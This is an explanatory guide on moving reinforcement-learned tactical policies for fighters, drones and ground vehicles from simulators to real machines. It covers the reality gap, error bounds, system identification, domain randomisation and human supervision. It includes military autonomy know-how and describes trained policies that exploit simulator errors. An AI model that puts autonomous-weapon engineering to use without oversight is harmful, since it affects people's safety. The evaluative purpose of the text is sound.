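# Moving an AI tactical policy from simulation onto tanks, drones and aircraft

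## What a tactical policy is and what moving it involves

A tactical policy is a trained computer program that decides how a military vehicle manoeuvres against an opponent. It might fly a fighter in a dogfight, steer a drone chasing another drone, or move a tank to a better position. Developers train these programs in simulators and then load them onto real machines. In August 2020 one such program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, reports in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that by December 2022 AI software from its air combat programme, ACE, was controlling a real, modified F-16 called the X-62A.

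No simulator exactly copies a real vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls the differences between simulation and reality the reality gap. It distinguishes this from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a given policy does in simulation and in reality. A policy that tolerates errors can have a small performance gap even where the reality gap is wide. A policy can also score very well in simulation by exploiting mistakes in the simulator's physics, and then fail on the vehicle.

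### A pursuit example

A chase between two small drones illustrates a tactical policy's inputs and outputs. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to pursue and another to evade, both for four-rotor drones weighing about 40 grams. In the simulator, the pursuer wins if the centres of the two drones come within 10 cm of each other, and the evader wins if it avoids this for ten seconds.

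Each policy receives 24 numbers fifty times a second. Nine describe the drone's orientation, three its velocity, three its rate of rotation and three its position in the arena. The last six give the opponent's relative position and velocity. The policy returns four numbers: how fast to roll, pitch and yaw, and how much thrust to apply. It has no memory of earlier moments and no input that identifies its opponent. The policy is a neural network with about 243,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, by a count of its layers.

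Reinforcement learning sets those weights by trial and error. The policy plays an encounter, collects a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The pursuer here earns up to 10 points for a capture and a little for closing the distance, and loses points for jerky commands or for leaving the arena. The evader earns 0.025 points for every time step it survives and loses 10 if the pursuer catches it. Formally, training looks for the policy π that maximises

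E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time step t, E is the average over many encounters, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues set γ to 0.998, so a reward ten seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Details of the reward show up in the behaviour. The capture bonus shrinks when the pursuer closes faster than 1.5 metres per second, and in 24 logged captures on real drones the median closing speed was 0.73.

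The policy also needs an opponent, and in self-play it trains against present and past copies of itself. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the arena for the AlphaDogfight Trials, used self-play for its strongest agents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the newest agent fights a library of its frozen predecessors. Once it wins often enough, a copy of it joins the library and the next version starts training. In a chase the two roles differ, so each side trains against stored versions of the other.

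Past copies matter because a policy can improve against its current opponent while getting worse against earlier ones. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, trained a pursuing drone to keep an evader in view, with each side always facing the other's latest version. Against one fixed evader, the pursuer in one training run kept its target in view 73% of the time after 10,000 updates, but only 54% at the end of training. How much a library of old opponents helps is less clear. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues measured each method's win rate against policies from rival methods, in whichever role it did worse. Training on a mixed population weighted towards difficult opponents scored 0.59, while training on the latest opponent alone scored 0.27. Tang and colleagues gave three methods equal amounts of experience and found that latest-opponent training had the best average in both roles,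 despite the forgetting. The tasks differ and both studies used only two or three training runs per method, so an evaluator should ask for results against old and unfamiliar opponents rather than infer them from the name of the training method.

### Why training happens in simulation

Each training run by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used 1.3 billion time steps of play across the two roles, after a shorter warm-up. At fifty steps a second, that is about 300 days of uninterrupted flying and, since no encounter lasts more than ten seconds, at least 2.6 million encounters. This much practice is feasible on a computer running 6,144 simulated arenas side by side, but not with a pair of real drones, which would crash in most of the early encounters. Other developers give figures on a similar scale. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), which trained a policy to keep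 aircraft apart, reports about a million episodes, or three years of simulated time. Helsing, the German company behind an air combat agent called Centaur, advertises decades of virtual air combat experience in as little as 24 hours.

Cost and danger grow with the size of the vehicle. For combat aircraft, a further obstacle is that data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and, in defence, often classified (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026, *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*).

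### Three layers of control

Control of a military vehicle can be divided into three layers. Mission orders specify where to go, what to protect and when to return. Tactical manoeuvre means choosing which way to turn and how fast to go, given what the opponent is doing. The inner-loop controller is conventional software that turns a command such as "roll at this rate" into movements of control surfaces, motors or tracks.

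The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) divides the software stack differently, into "flight autonomy", which the aircraft's manufacturer supplies, and "mission autonomy", which covers both tactical and mission-level functions. A product sold as mission autonomy may therefore contain a learned tactical policy, hand-written rules, or both.

The simpler agents that DeMay and colleagues built for the AlphaDogfight Trials had a hand-written tactical layer. One rule was roughly to fly straight at the target at maximum speed if the target was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose. Lower-level control loops then worked out the stick and throttle movements. A learned policy replaces the rule and leaves most of the rest of the system unchanged. Dantas and colleagues, for example, started with a scripted controller for a simulated F-16 and replaced only its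 engagement branch with a learned policy. The branches for collision avoidance, threat reactions and return to base did not change.

Developers differ in how much low-level control they give the policy. Search (2025), a US Air Force test pilot, reports in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents in ACE controlled the stick, rudder and throttle.

| Learned policy | What it commands | What conventional software still does |
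|---|---|---|
| Simulated F-16 (Dantas and colleagues) | Heading and airspeed, held for about five seconds | Flies the aircraft to that heading and speed |
| F-16 agents in ACE (Search) | Stick, rudder and throttle | Keeps an unstable airframe flyable |
| Small drones (Sánchez Roncero and colleagues) | Turn rates and thrust, 50 times a second | Sets the four motors, 500 times a second |

Even the F-16 agents do not move the control surfaces directly. The aircraft is unstable by design, and its flight control system determines how the surfaces move in response to stick commands, whether a pilot or a program sends them. A policy that controls the vehicle at a lower level can use more of its agility, but more of the simulated physics has to be right, because the policy has adapted to how the simulated vehicle responds.

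A learned policy in the middle layer changes two things for an evaluator. First, nobody can predict what the policy will do at eleven miles by reading its 243,000 weights, as an engineer could by reading a hand-written rule, so evidence about its behaviour has to come mostly from running it. Second, the inner loop receives commands that no designer chose. The developers of the air traffic policy found that wiring its output directly to the vehicle's controller caused oscillations, partly because the vehicle moved differently from the simulated one and partly because a policy can score well without giving smooth commands.

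### What is physically moved

The main thing moved onto the vehicle is a file of weights. The weights are frozen after training, so the vehicle carries no reward function and learns nothing in use. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) defines what roboticists call "zero-shot" transfer as putting the policy into the real world unmodified and with no further training there.

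The file is useless without code that prepares its inputs. On the real vehicle, this code has to produce the same 24 numbers as in the simulator, in the same order, units and frame of reference, and handle missing data the same way. Tang and colleagues, for instance, fill in a fixed placeholder whenever the opponent is out of view. Preparing the inputs can be much easier in a demonstration than in eventual use. In both drone studies a motion-capture system in the room tracked the drones, so neither drone had to find its opponent with its own sensors. Search notes that the X-62A agent likewise received its adversary's state directly, as perhaps fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors might deliver megabits per second. VENOM, a later Air Force programme using operational F-16s, aims to build the agent's inputs from the aircraft's own sensors.

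On the output side, an interface converts the policy's numbers into commands that the vehicle's controller accepts. The US Air Force is standardising this interface for its uncrewed fighters, and its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents flights on two airframes as proof that mission software can be separated from particular hardware. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes swapping software between aircraft in hours. That claim is about whether the software connects, and a policy trained on the flight behaviour of one airframe can connect to another and still fly it badly.

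Finally, the policy needs a computer to run on, either aboard the vehicle or connected to it by a link. Tang and colleagues ran each policy on a small processor aboard its drone, which limited the policy to 60 decisions a second. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues ran the policies on a computer off the drones and sent commands over a link. Both were real flight tests, but only the first shows that the policy can run on the vehicle's own computer.

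A policy can score about the same in flight as in simulation despite the reality gap, because in a contest the gap affects both sides and the effects can cancel in the score. In ten flights by Tang and colleagues, the pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% in matching simulated runs. But the spread between runs was about three times as wide in flight, and both drones flew more slowly than their simulated versions.

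### Who is in control

A human in the loop approves each action the machine proposes before it happens, whereas a human on the loop lets the machine act by itself but supervises it and can intervene. The X-62A carried a safety pilot, a person on board who watches the policy and can take control at once.

These terms apply to individual functions, so one aircraft can mix them. Saab (2025) reports that in the 2025 test flights of its Gripen E fighter, Centaur controlled the manoeuvres but only cued the pilot to fire, so the pilot was on the loop for flying and in the loop for the weapon. Nobody can approve fifty commands a second, so a human in the loop of a fast tactical policy has to approve something larger, such as the decision to start an engagement.

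### Scripted autopilots and software that advises

A scripted autopilot follows rules that a programmer wrote, but its behavior can look tactical to an observer. DeMay and colleagues describe one scripted opponent that brakes sharply when an enemy closes in from behind, so that the enemy overshoots. Advisory software recommends a move and leaves a person to carry it out. It may use machine learning, but its errors affect the vehicle only if the person acts on them.

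Press reports blur these categories. Saab wrote that the Gripen E gave control to Centaur during the flights. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* described a pilot following the agent's commands, which would make Centaur an adviser. Breaking Defense opened with the cue to fire and mentioned the handover of control afterwards. The phrase "AI pilot" is also ambiguous. Open Arsenal's page collects news reports that use it for the Air Force's autonomy software, including a product called Sidekick. In one flight listed there, an uncrewed aircraft with Sidekick installed spent more than four hours carrying out commands from an operator on the ground, which shows that the interface works but is little evidence of how the software makes tactical decisions. A reader can usually tell the categories apart by checking what the software's output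 was connected to and whether the rule behind it was trained or programmed.

### From simulator to authorised use

The steps overlap in practice, and a failure at one often sends developers back to an earlier one.

1. Find where the simulator and the vehicle differ. Which differences change what the policy does, and has anyone measured them on the real vehicle?
2. Train the policy to tolerate them. Does it still work across the whole range of conditions it will meet?
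3. Correct the goals and opponents. Does a high score stand for something a commander wants, against an enemy unlike the ones in training?
4. Limit the policy on board. What happens to a dangerous command in the moment after the policy issues it?
5. Test in stages on real vehicles. Was it the same software each time, and what did the test team supply that a real opponent would not?
6. Work out how much the tests prove. How often could the policy fail and still have produced these results?
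7. Hand over control and take it back. Will the person notice a problem in time to act on it?
8. Decide on authorisation. Who accepts the remaining risk, for which uses, and which changes to the software cancel the approval?

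## Finding where the simulator and the vehicle differ

A simulator can be wrong about how the vehicle moves or about what its sensors report, and Aljalbout and colleagues define a gap for each. The dynamics gap compares what happens after the same command in the same situation:

G_dyn = E₍s,a₎ [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

The state s is everything that matters about the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment, such as its speed or the ground under its tracks, and a is the command. T(· | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, once for the simulator and once for reality. D is any measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E averages over the states and commands that occur on the real vehicle. The perception gap has the same form, with O(· | s) for the readings that the sensors might give in state s:

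G_perc = Eₛ [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

The performance gap belongs to one policy, π. If J is the policy's average discounted reward, the quantity that training maximises, then

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The first two averages cover only what the real vehicle does, so they leave out errors in conditions it never meets. A simulator also has no single gap, because a policy that turns harder visits different states, where the simulator may be much less accurate. A developer who calls a simulator validated should be able to say for which manoeuvres. The performance gap means little without the real score, because a policy that crashes immediately in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero.

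### Why an imperfect simulator can be good enough

Aljalbout and colleagues point out that an exact simulator is neither achievable nor necessary. Much of a policy's tolerance for simulator errors comes from feedback. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained policies to balance a five-tonne skid-steer loader on its two front wheels. A skid-steer vehicle turns like a tank, by driving its left and right sides at different speeds. The real machine settled at an average angle about 2 degrees smaller than the simulated one. It still stayed up because the policy keeps reading the tilt and correcting it, whatever caused the error.

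Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, found a bug in their simulator's equations of motion only after the policy had successfully flown a fixed-wing drone. The bug had made turning roughly twice as hard in simulation as it should have been. It probably helped that the error made turning harder rather than easier. A simulator that made turning twice as easy would have taught the policy to rely on turns that the aircraft could not make.

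### Sources of the gap and their symptoms

**Air.** A typical simulator computes aerodynamic forces from a short formula with measured coefficients, and either leaves out turbulence or replaces it with simple random noise. Wrong coefficients cause consistent errors, such as turns that always come out too wide. Turbulence makes flights that began almost identically end differently. Measuring the coefficients on the actual vehicle helps correct the consistent errors. In tests of the drone simulator *Crazyflow* (2026), replacing only a rival simulator's drag values, which came from older literature, with measured ones significantly reduced the rival's error. Leaving out the torque that a rotor exerts on the drone's body as the rotor speeds up made the harder trajectories unstable.

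Good measurements are hard to get, though. Van Hamersveld and colleagues flew their 2.9 kg drone three times to estimate its coefficients. The model's fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for lift but only 0.28 for rolling and 0.12 for sideways force.

**Ground.** Soil is even harder to simulate because it changes from one metre to the next. Tracks and wheels grip, slip and sink, but simulators often reduce contact to a few points with a fixed friction rule. According to *Sim2Dust* (2025), the classical models of wheels on soft ground need a lot of test data and still work poorly on natural terrain. *ADEPT* (2025) notes that most route planners use simplified models of motion because fully simulating sand, mud or snow takes too much computing. The simulator behind *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) has a detailed off-road tyre model, but its makers tuned it to measurements on one fine-grained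 dry soil in Michigan, which provide little evidence of how tyres would behave on the same soil after rain.

The difference shows up as slip, with the vehicle turning less than it did in simulation or wandering off its heading. In *Digital Twin Modeling of a Highly Automated Agricultural Tractor* (2026), the simulated tractor held its heading more steadily than the real one. Terrain and slip are the most likely causes, although the real tractor also drove further. A simple soil model can be wrong even when tested against a more detailed simulation of soil. The mapping method in *In-Situ Soil-Property Estimation and Bayesian Mapping with a Simulated Compact Track Loader* (2025) mispredicted how loose earth settles, mainly because it treated some values that vary with the ground as constant.

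**Battery.** The force from an electric motor depends on the battery's voltage, which falls as the battery empties and dips further whenever the motors draw a lot of current. Simulators rarely include these voltage changes because the dip also depends on temperature, age and recent load. The symptom is a manoeuvre that works early in a flight and fails later.

*Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) studies the effect on a 38-gram drone. The drone's own software compensates for falling voltage by driving the motors harder, but it can't do this for a motor already at full power. A sharp turn can push one motor to full power while the others are still below it. The software then reduces power to all four to keep the drone's attitude under control, so the drone loses thrust mid-turn. When the drone flew circles at 3.84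 metres per second, a policy that could read the voltage had a tracking error of 7.2 cm, compared with 8.5 cm for a policy that could not but had the same command limits.

**Actuators.** Motors, hydraulic valves and steering gear respond late, but many simulators treat them as instant. Firmware between the policy and the motor may also smooth or limit commands in ways the manufacturer does not disclose. The symptoms are jerky or sluggish movement and, at worst, growing oscillations. These grow because the vehicle has already moved by the time a correction takes effect, so the correction pushes it past where it should be and the next one has to be larger.

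The loader's hydraulics respond so slowly and irregularly that the model Lorentz and colleagues trained to predict its wheel speed needed the previous 1.8 seconds of commands and speeds. Errors can also differ between left and right turns. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a small vehicle with its simulated copy. The simulated left turns were 45% too tight and the right turns only 14%, probably because the developers had calibrated the steering on right turns. The simulated braking distance was 12% too short.

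*Learning to Throw* (2026) measured the effect of such omissions on a quadrotor that flings a load hanging from a cable at a target two metres away. The researchers retrained the policy four times, each time simplifying one part of the simulator: aerodynamics, motor lag, the drone's low-level controller or the flexible cable. Each simplification made the real landing error 2.9 to 4.4 times as large. The duration of the throw hardly changed, so timing the throws alone would not have revealed the problem.

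**Mass and balance.** Fuel, ammunition and cargo change a vehicle's weight and center of mass. If the simulator has these wrong, the vehicle usually overshoots or undershoots. Lorentz and colleagues trained the loader to swing up onto two wheels with its arm at 29 to 31 degrees. At 31 degrees, the real machine succeeded in all 12 attempts. At 34 degrees, it overshot and hit the ground with its bucket in 3 of 14 attempts, which they attributed to the greater inertia.

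**Sensors.** Simulators commonly add independent random noise of a fixed size to every reading. Real errors vary with speed, temperature and light, and they persist, so a sensor that reads high now will probably read high a moment later. A policy can average out independent noise, but a persistent error will lead it off course. Simulating some noise is still much better than simulating none. The loader policies trained without it did not perform reliably on the machine.

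Sensors also drop out or produce false detections. In one flight by van Hamersveld and colleagues, the camera system lost the other aircraft for at least 1.7 seconds. In another, it locked on to something else in the sky, possibly a bird, which the people on the ground also mistook for the aircraft. The simulator included dropouts but not false detections.

**Data rate and delay.** Each link between sensor, computer and actuator adds delay, and so does computing. *E2E-Fly* (2026) traces a quadrotor's delay mainly to motor response and communication. The simulator in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* leaves out its planner's computing time. A low data rate works like a delay because the policy acts on old readings. Delay is easy to confuse with a slow actuator because the symptoms are similar. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors*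 (2026) warns that delay alone can cause growing oscillations. After watching their simulation run, the tractor's developers concluded that most of the error in its steering angles came from passing data between programs, not from the physics.

**Wear** loosens joints and fatigues materials, and heat changes how motors and sensors behave. Aljalbout and colleagues list the symptoms as slow drift in performance and new vibrations. A single day of testing is unlikely to show either. An evaluator should ask when the developers took the vehicle measurements used in the simulator, and whether they took them from the same vehicle that will run the policy.

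### Which differences matter most

Any ranking of these differences by vehicle type is partly a judgement, because so many of the published measurements come from small drones. For small drones, motor lag, delay and drag rank highest, along with battery voltage when the policy flies near the drone's thrust limit.

For tanks, soil contact and the lag of a heavy drivetrain probably matter most, and turbulence hardly matters. The loader is a useful stand-in for a tank because of its weight, hydraulics and steering. But it runs on wheels and weighs about a tenth as much as a main battle tank, and Lorentz and colleagues tested it at low speed.

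Battery sag is not an issue in a fighter. How accurately the simulator models the aerodynamics and the flight control system's response matters most in hard manoeuvres, where small errors determine whether the aircraft can complete a turn. Perception may matter just as much, but the ACE flights provide little evidence about it because the X-62A's agent received its opponent's state directly. Search predicts that both the inputs and the available actions will be far more diverse in live air combat than they were in ACE.

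### How a policy comes to exploit simulator errors

A policy's simulated score can be written as its real score plus an error that depends on the policy:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

An engineer who designs a controller by hand runs into the simulator's errors more or less by chance, and some help while others hurt. Training, by contrast, tries an enormous number of small variations and keeps whatever raises J_sim. A variation can raise J_sim by being better or by having a larger e, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish the two. A longer, more thorough search will therefore find more of the simulator's favourable errors. As a result, the policy with the best simulated score is likely to lose more than the average policy when it moves to the vehicle.

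To protect the loader during tests, Lorentz and colleagues fitted a bar with a roller at the back and small wheels on the bucket. They left both out of the simulated machine's contact shapes so that the policy could not learn to lean on them. The precaution seems sensible, because early in training the policy learned to lift the loader's front wheels and steady it on its rear underside, which the simulator did include. Only a gradually increasing penalty stopped this behaviour.

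Simulators built for testing can teach a policy dangerous behavior if they are used for training. In the simulator from *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, a vehicle that hits an obstacle drives straight through it, and the simulator records the collision. This works for counting a planner's collisions, but a policy trained there without a penalty for collisions would learn that the quickest route goes through the obstacles.

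### Why small errors grow

Each step of a simulation starts from where the last one ended, so a simulator that is nearly right at every step can be badly wrong about a whole engagement. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, limits how wrong. Kearns and Singh first proved it in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for one policy running in two worlds, with rewards between 0 and 1:

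| V_real − V_sim | ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / ( 2 (1 − γ)² )

V is the policy's expected discounted reward from a given starting state, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the reward. ε_T is the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities. The L1 error for a given state is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference in probability between the two worlds.

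Suppose the rewards are exact, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.01. The highest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5. An L1 error of 0.01 means that the simulator assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step. This error alone could reduce the policy's return by almost half of the highest possible return.

The squared term is responsible. 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count, here 100, or two seconds at fifty decisions a second. It is squared because an error can happen at any of those steps, and each error can spoil all the reward that would have followed.

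The figure depends on which form of the lemma one uses. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), for instance, measures the error by total variation, which is half the L1 distance. An error of 0.01 on that scale is 0.02 in L1 terms, and the bound doubles to 99. Lobel and Parr also show that the classical form overstates the damage, because it lets the same probability go astray more than once. Their own bound is

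1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ (1 − ε_T / 2))

which gives 33.1 for the same numbers. No smaller bound is possible, because they construct a case that reaches it. In one world the policy earns 1 at every step forever. In the other, each step carries a 0.5% chance of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. For a vehicle, this is like a way of crashing that the simulator lacks, with one chance in 200 at every step.

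Both bounds get looser as the horizon grows. With the discount of 0.998 used for the pursuing drones, the maximum return is 500. The classical bound is then about 1,250, which is uninformative because it exceeds that maximum, and the tight bound is 357. Both bounds apply to the difference between a single policy's returns in the simulator and on the real vehicle. A policy trained in the simulator can fall short of the best possible policy on the real vehicle by up to twice as much.

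These numbers all describe the worst case, in which every error makes the outcome worse and nothing corrects it. The L1 measure also suits vehicles poorly, because it ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a deterministic simulator places a drone one millimetre from where it really ends up, the L1 error is 2, the largest possible value. The lemma helps explain why the horizon matters, but it isn't a practical way to certify a tank.

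A related result in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures errors by distance instead. If each step adds an error of at most Δ, and the dynamics multiply an existing difference by at most K per step, then after n steps the error is at most

Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

If each step adds an error of 1 cm, the total after 50 steps is below 10 cm with K at 0.9, 50 cm with K at 1, and more than two metres with K at 1.05. Good feedback shrinks differences from step to step, which is how the loader could balance despite its imperfect simulator. Near a stall, a skid or a rollover, differences grow quickly, so the same small modelling error leads to a much larger total error.

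### Tracing a fault to its source

When a policy works in simulation and fails outdoors, the physics, sensors, timing and software have all changed at once. To find the cause, developers change them one at a time, and they can make the first comparison in a second simulator, without a vehicle. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that even moving agents from their training environment into a pilot-training simulator requires matching inputs, command formats and flight dynamics. If a policy fails in the second simulator, developers can look for a mismatch in the interface before risking an aircraft.

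**Command replay.** The next step takes the policy out of the loop. The developers record the commands and movements of the real vehicle, start the simulator in the same state, feed it the same commands and compare the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as the average squared distance between them:

E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ sₜ_sim − sₜ_real ‖²

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and T is the number of steps. Because no policy corrects mistakes, a difference between the paths must come from the simulator, the starting state or the measurements. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) applies the method to a small electric vehicle over five manoeuvres, from a straight line to a figure of eight. The initial model did not capture the vehicle's sideways motion, so it drifted outwards in the complicated manoeuvres, an error that a straight-line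 test alone would have missed.

Replay can also isolate one part of a vehicle. Lorentz and colleagues sent the same commands to the loader twice, once on flat ground and once on a jack with its wheels in the air. The wheel speeds were almost identical, so the load on the wheels barely affected how the drive responded, and the researchers could model the drive separately from the ground. The usual way to measure delay is to send a step command, a sudden change that is then held constant, and time how long the vehicle takes to follow. *E2E-Fly* uses this method on a drone.

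A low replay error does not guarantee good transfer. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues replayed flights by three racing policies through their model of the drone's motors and battery. The policy with the lowest electrical replay error was not the one whose real lap times best matched the simulated ones. Replay also helped them narrow down why tracking errors were larger in reality than in simulation when the drone flew circles at 4.08 metres per second. It reproduced the voltage and thrust fairly well, so the battery model was unlikely to be the cause. In the real flights, the policy commanded less total thrust than in simulation, and the motors hit their limits more often. The remaining possible causes were errors in estimating the drone's state, the recent history of its controller, and turning forces that depend on the manoeuvre.

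Replay cannot show how well policies will transfer, so Aljalbout and colleagues also describe a check in which developers run several policies in simulation and in reality, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is near 1, an improvement in simulation probably carries over to reality. Choosing the policy that scores best in simulation is little better than choosing at random when the correlation is near 0.

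In *ASTER*, Cao, Zhou and Li (2026) flew a quadrotor with a hanging load through vertical loops and compared the flights with simulation.

| Manoeuvre | Time, simulated | Time, flown | Top speed, simulated | Top speed, flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | 3.83 m/s | 4.01 m/s |
| Double loop | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | 7.05 m/s | 6.63 m/s |

Top speeds in simulation and flight agree within 6%, but the single loop took 37% longer in flight. Cao and colleagues observe that the discrepancies shrink in the longer manoeuvre and take this as a sign of consistency. However, the delays are similar in absolute terms, at 0.36 and 0.27 seconds. The drone may lose a roughly fixed amount of time in each manoeuvre, for example by starting slowly, but two manoeuvres are too few to tell. Cao and colleagues don't explain the delays, though errors in camera-based vision cannot have caused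 them because a motion-capture system supplied the positions. Replaying the flight's commands in the simulator would show whether the real drone responded more slowly or the policy issued different commands.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the way it is travelling, with 98 simulated ones. The comparison shows the value of splitting a manoeuvre into parts. The car rotated by the same amount in both, but at different rates, mostly because its speed differed. Without matched conditions, this could have looked like a steering fault.

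**Separating control from perception.** Van Hamersveld and colleagues could not at first tell whether the controller or the camera was causing their failed flights, so they replaced the real target with a virtual one. A program calculated where an object at chosen coordinates would appear in the camera image and passed this to the rest of the system as if the camera had detected it. The drone, the wind and the policy were still real. The drone reached the virtual target in five of six attempts, which showed that the controller had transferred. Later failures with real target aircraft therefore suggested a problem with perception. The failed attempt with the virtual target remains unexplained because the team had not logged the estimated target position that the policy received.

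The faults they did find were in the policy's inputs and had little to do with aerodynamics. In early flights the policy received telemetry 10 to 20 times a second, after training at 40 to 50. At 10 Hz, a policy that makes 50 decisions a second bases five in a row on the same reading. Matching the rates was one of the keys to successful flight. Another fault involved an input that gave the time since the encounter began. In simulation this clock restarted with every episode, but on the aircraft the program ran continuously while a person switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the clock ran far past any value seen in training and the policy became unpredictable. Replaying commands would have revealed neither fault, because a replay tests only how the aircraft responds to commands.

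Odd behaviour in flight can be learned in simulation rather than caused by the transfer. The drone visibly yawed from side to side as it flew. The policy did the same in simulation, so it must have learned the behaviour there, even though such yawing looks like a typical symptom of delay.

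## Training the policy to tolerate the differences

Developers who know where a simulator is wrong can correct it, or they can train a policy that works despite the error. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the published methods the same way, into those that reduce the reality gap and those that overcome it. The methods work well together, and both of the champion-beating racing drones described below relied on more than one.

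| Remedy | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| System identification: measure the vehicle and set the simulator's parameters to match | Test runs as demanding as the manoeuvres the policy will perform, repeated after repairs | The simulator matches gentle recordings but not hard ones |
| Domain randomisation: vary the parameters during training | Lower speed and longer training | Timid behaviour inside the range, sudden failure outside it |
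| Residual model: learn the simulator's remaining errors from recordings | Very accurate recordings of the real vehicle | Good results only in the place and conditions of the recordings |
| Adaptation: let the policy infer conditions from its recent past | Harder training and more situations to test | Mistakes at the start or just after conditions change |
| Fine-tuning: continue training with real data | Wear, crashes and repeated tests | Better results on the practised task, worse results on others |

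The signs of failure follow from how each method works, and published tests document only some of them.

### Measuring the vehicle

System identification looks for the parameters that best reproduce recordings of the real vehicle. If ξ is the list of parameters, such as mass, drag and motor lag, developers choose the values that make the replay error smallest:

ξ̂ = arg min_ξ Σₜ ‖ sₜ_sim(ξ) − sₜ_real ‖²

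The recordings need to cover the manoeuvres that the policy will perform. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a racing drone they programmed at Delft University of Technology. They estimated its parameters from high-speed flights and, based on the data, added drag and thrust terms that their simpler earlier model lacked. To measure how rotation about one axis disturbs rotation about the others, they removed the propellers, threw the drone spinning into the air and read its gyroscope.

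Measurements also go out of date. The drone's camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle changed after crashes and repairs. The team would then fly the track with one of its safer policies, and a program would adjust the assumed camera angles until the gate positions predicted from the drone's estimated position matched those in the images. In ten simulated tests with initial errors of up to 2 degrees, the average error afterwards was 0.14 to 0.71 degrees, depending on the axis.

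Some simulation parameters need to be much more accurate than others. In *AirGym*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed a simulated drone after its policy had learned to hover. With more rotational inertia, slower motors, weaker turning forces or delayed feedback, the drone still returned almost exactly to its height. But a 20% error in the hover throttle, the setting that just supports the drone's weight, left it 43 cm too high or 64 cm too low, depending on the direction of the error. A sensitivity test like this takes almost no effort and shows which parameters to measure first.

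Even careful measurement of a vehicle may not be enough to make a policy work outside simulation. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch, and trained a policy for each on the measured values alone. In simulation, the policies passed about 46 and 59 gates in 12 seconds, but the real drones passed between 5 and 13.

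### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation draws new simulator parameters for each training episode, so the policy has to work with all of them. If J(π, ξ) is the average discounted reward of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ, and p(ξ) is the distribution that the developer draws from, training looks for

π* = arg max_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ]

Ordinary training is the special case in which p allows only one ξ.

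A small example shows why a wider range makes a policy safer but slower. A vehicle has to drive round a bend with a radius of 20 metres, and the policy chooses only its speed. The vehicle slides off if it goes faster than √(μgr), where μ is the grip of the ground, g is 9.81 m/s² and r is the radius. The policy earns one point for each metre per second of speed if the vehicle stays on the road, and loses 50 points if it slides. It cannot measure the grip beforehand. The simulator's best estimate of the grip is 0.5, and the developer varies it evenly around that value.

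| Range in training | Grip values | Best speed | Slides if the real grip is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 9.9 m/s | 0.5 |
| ±20% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 8.9 m/s | 0.4 |
| ±40% | 0.3 to 0.7 | 7.7 m/s | 0.3 |

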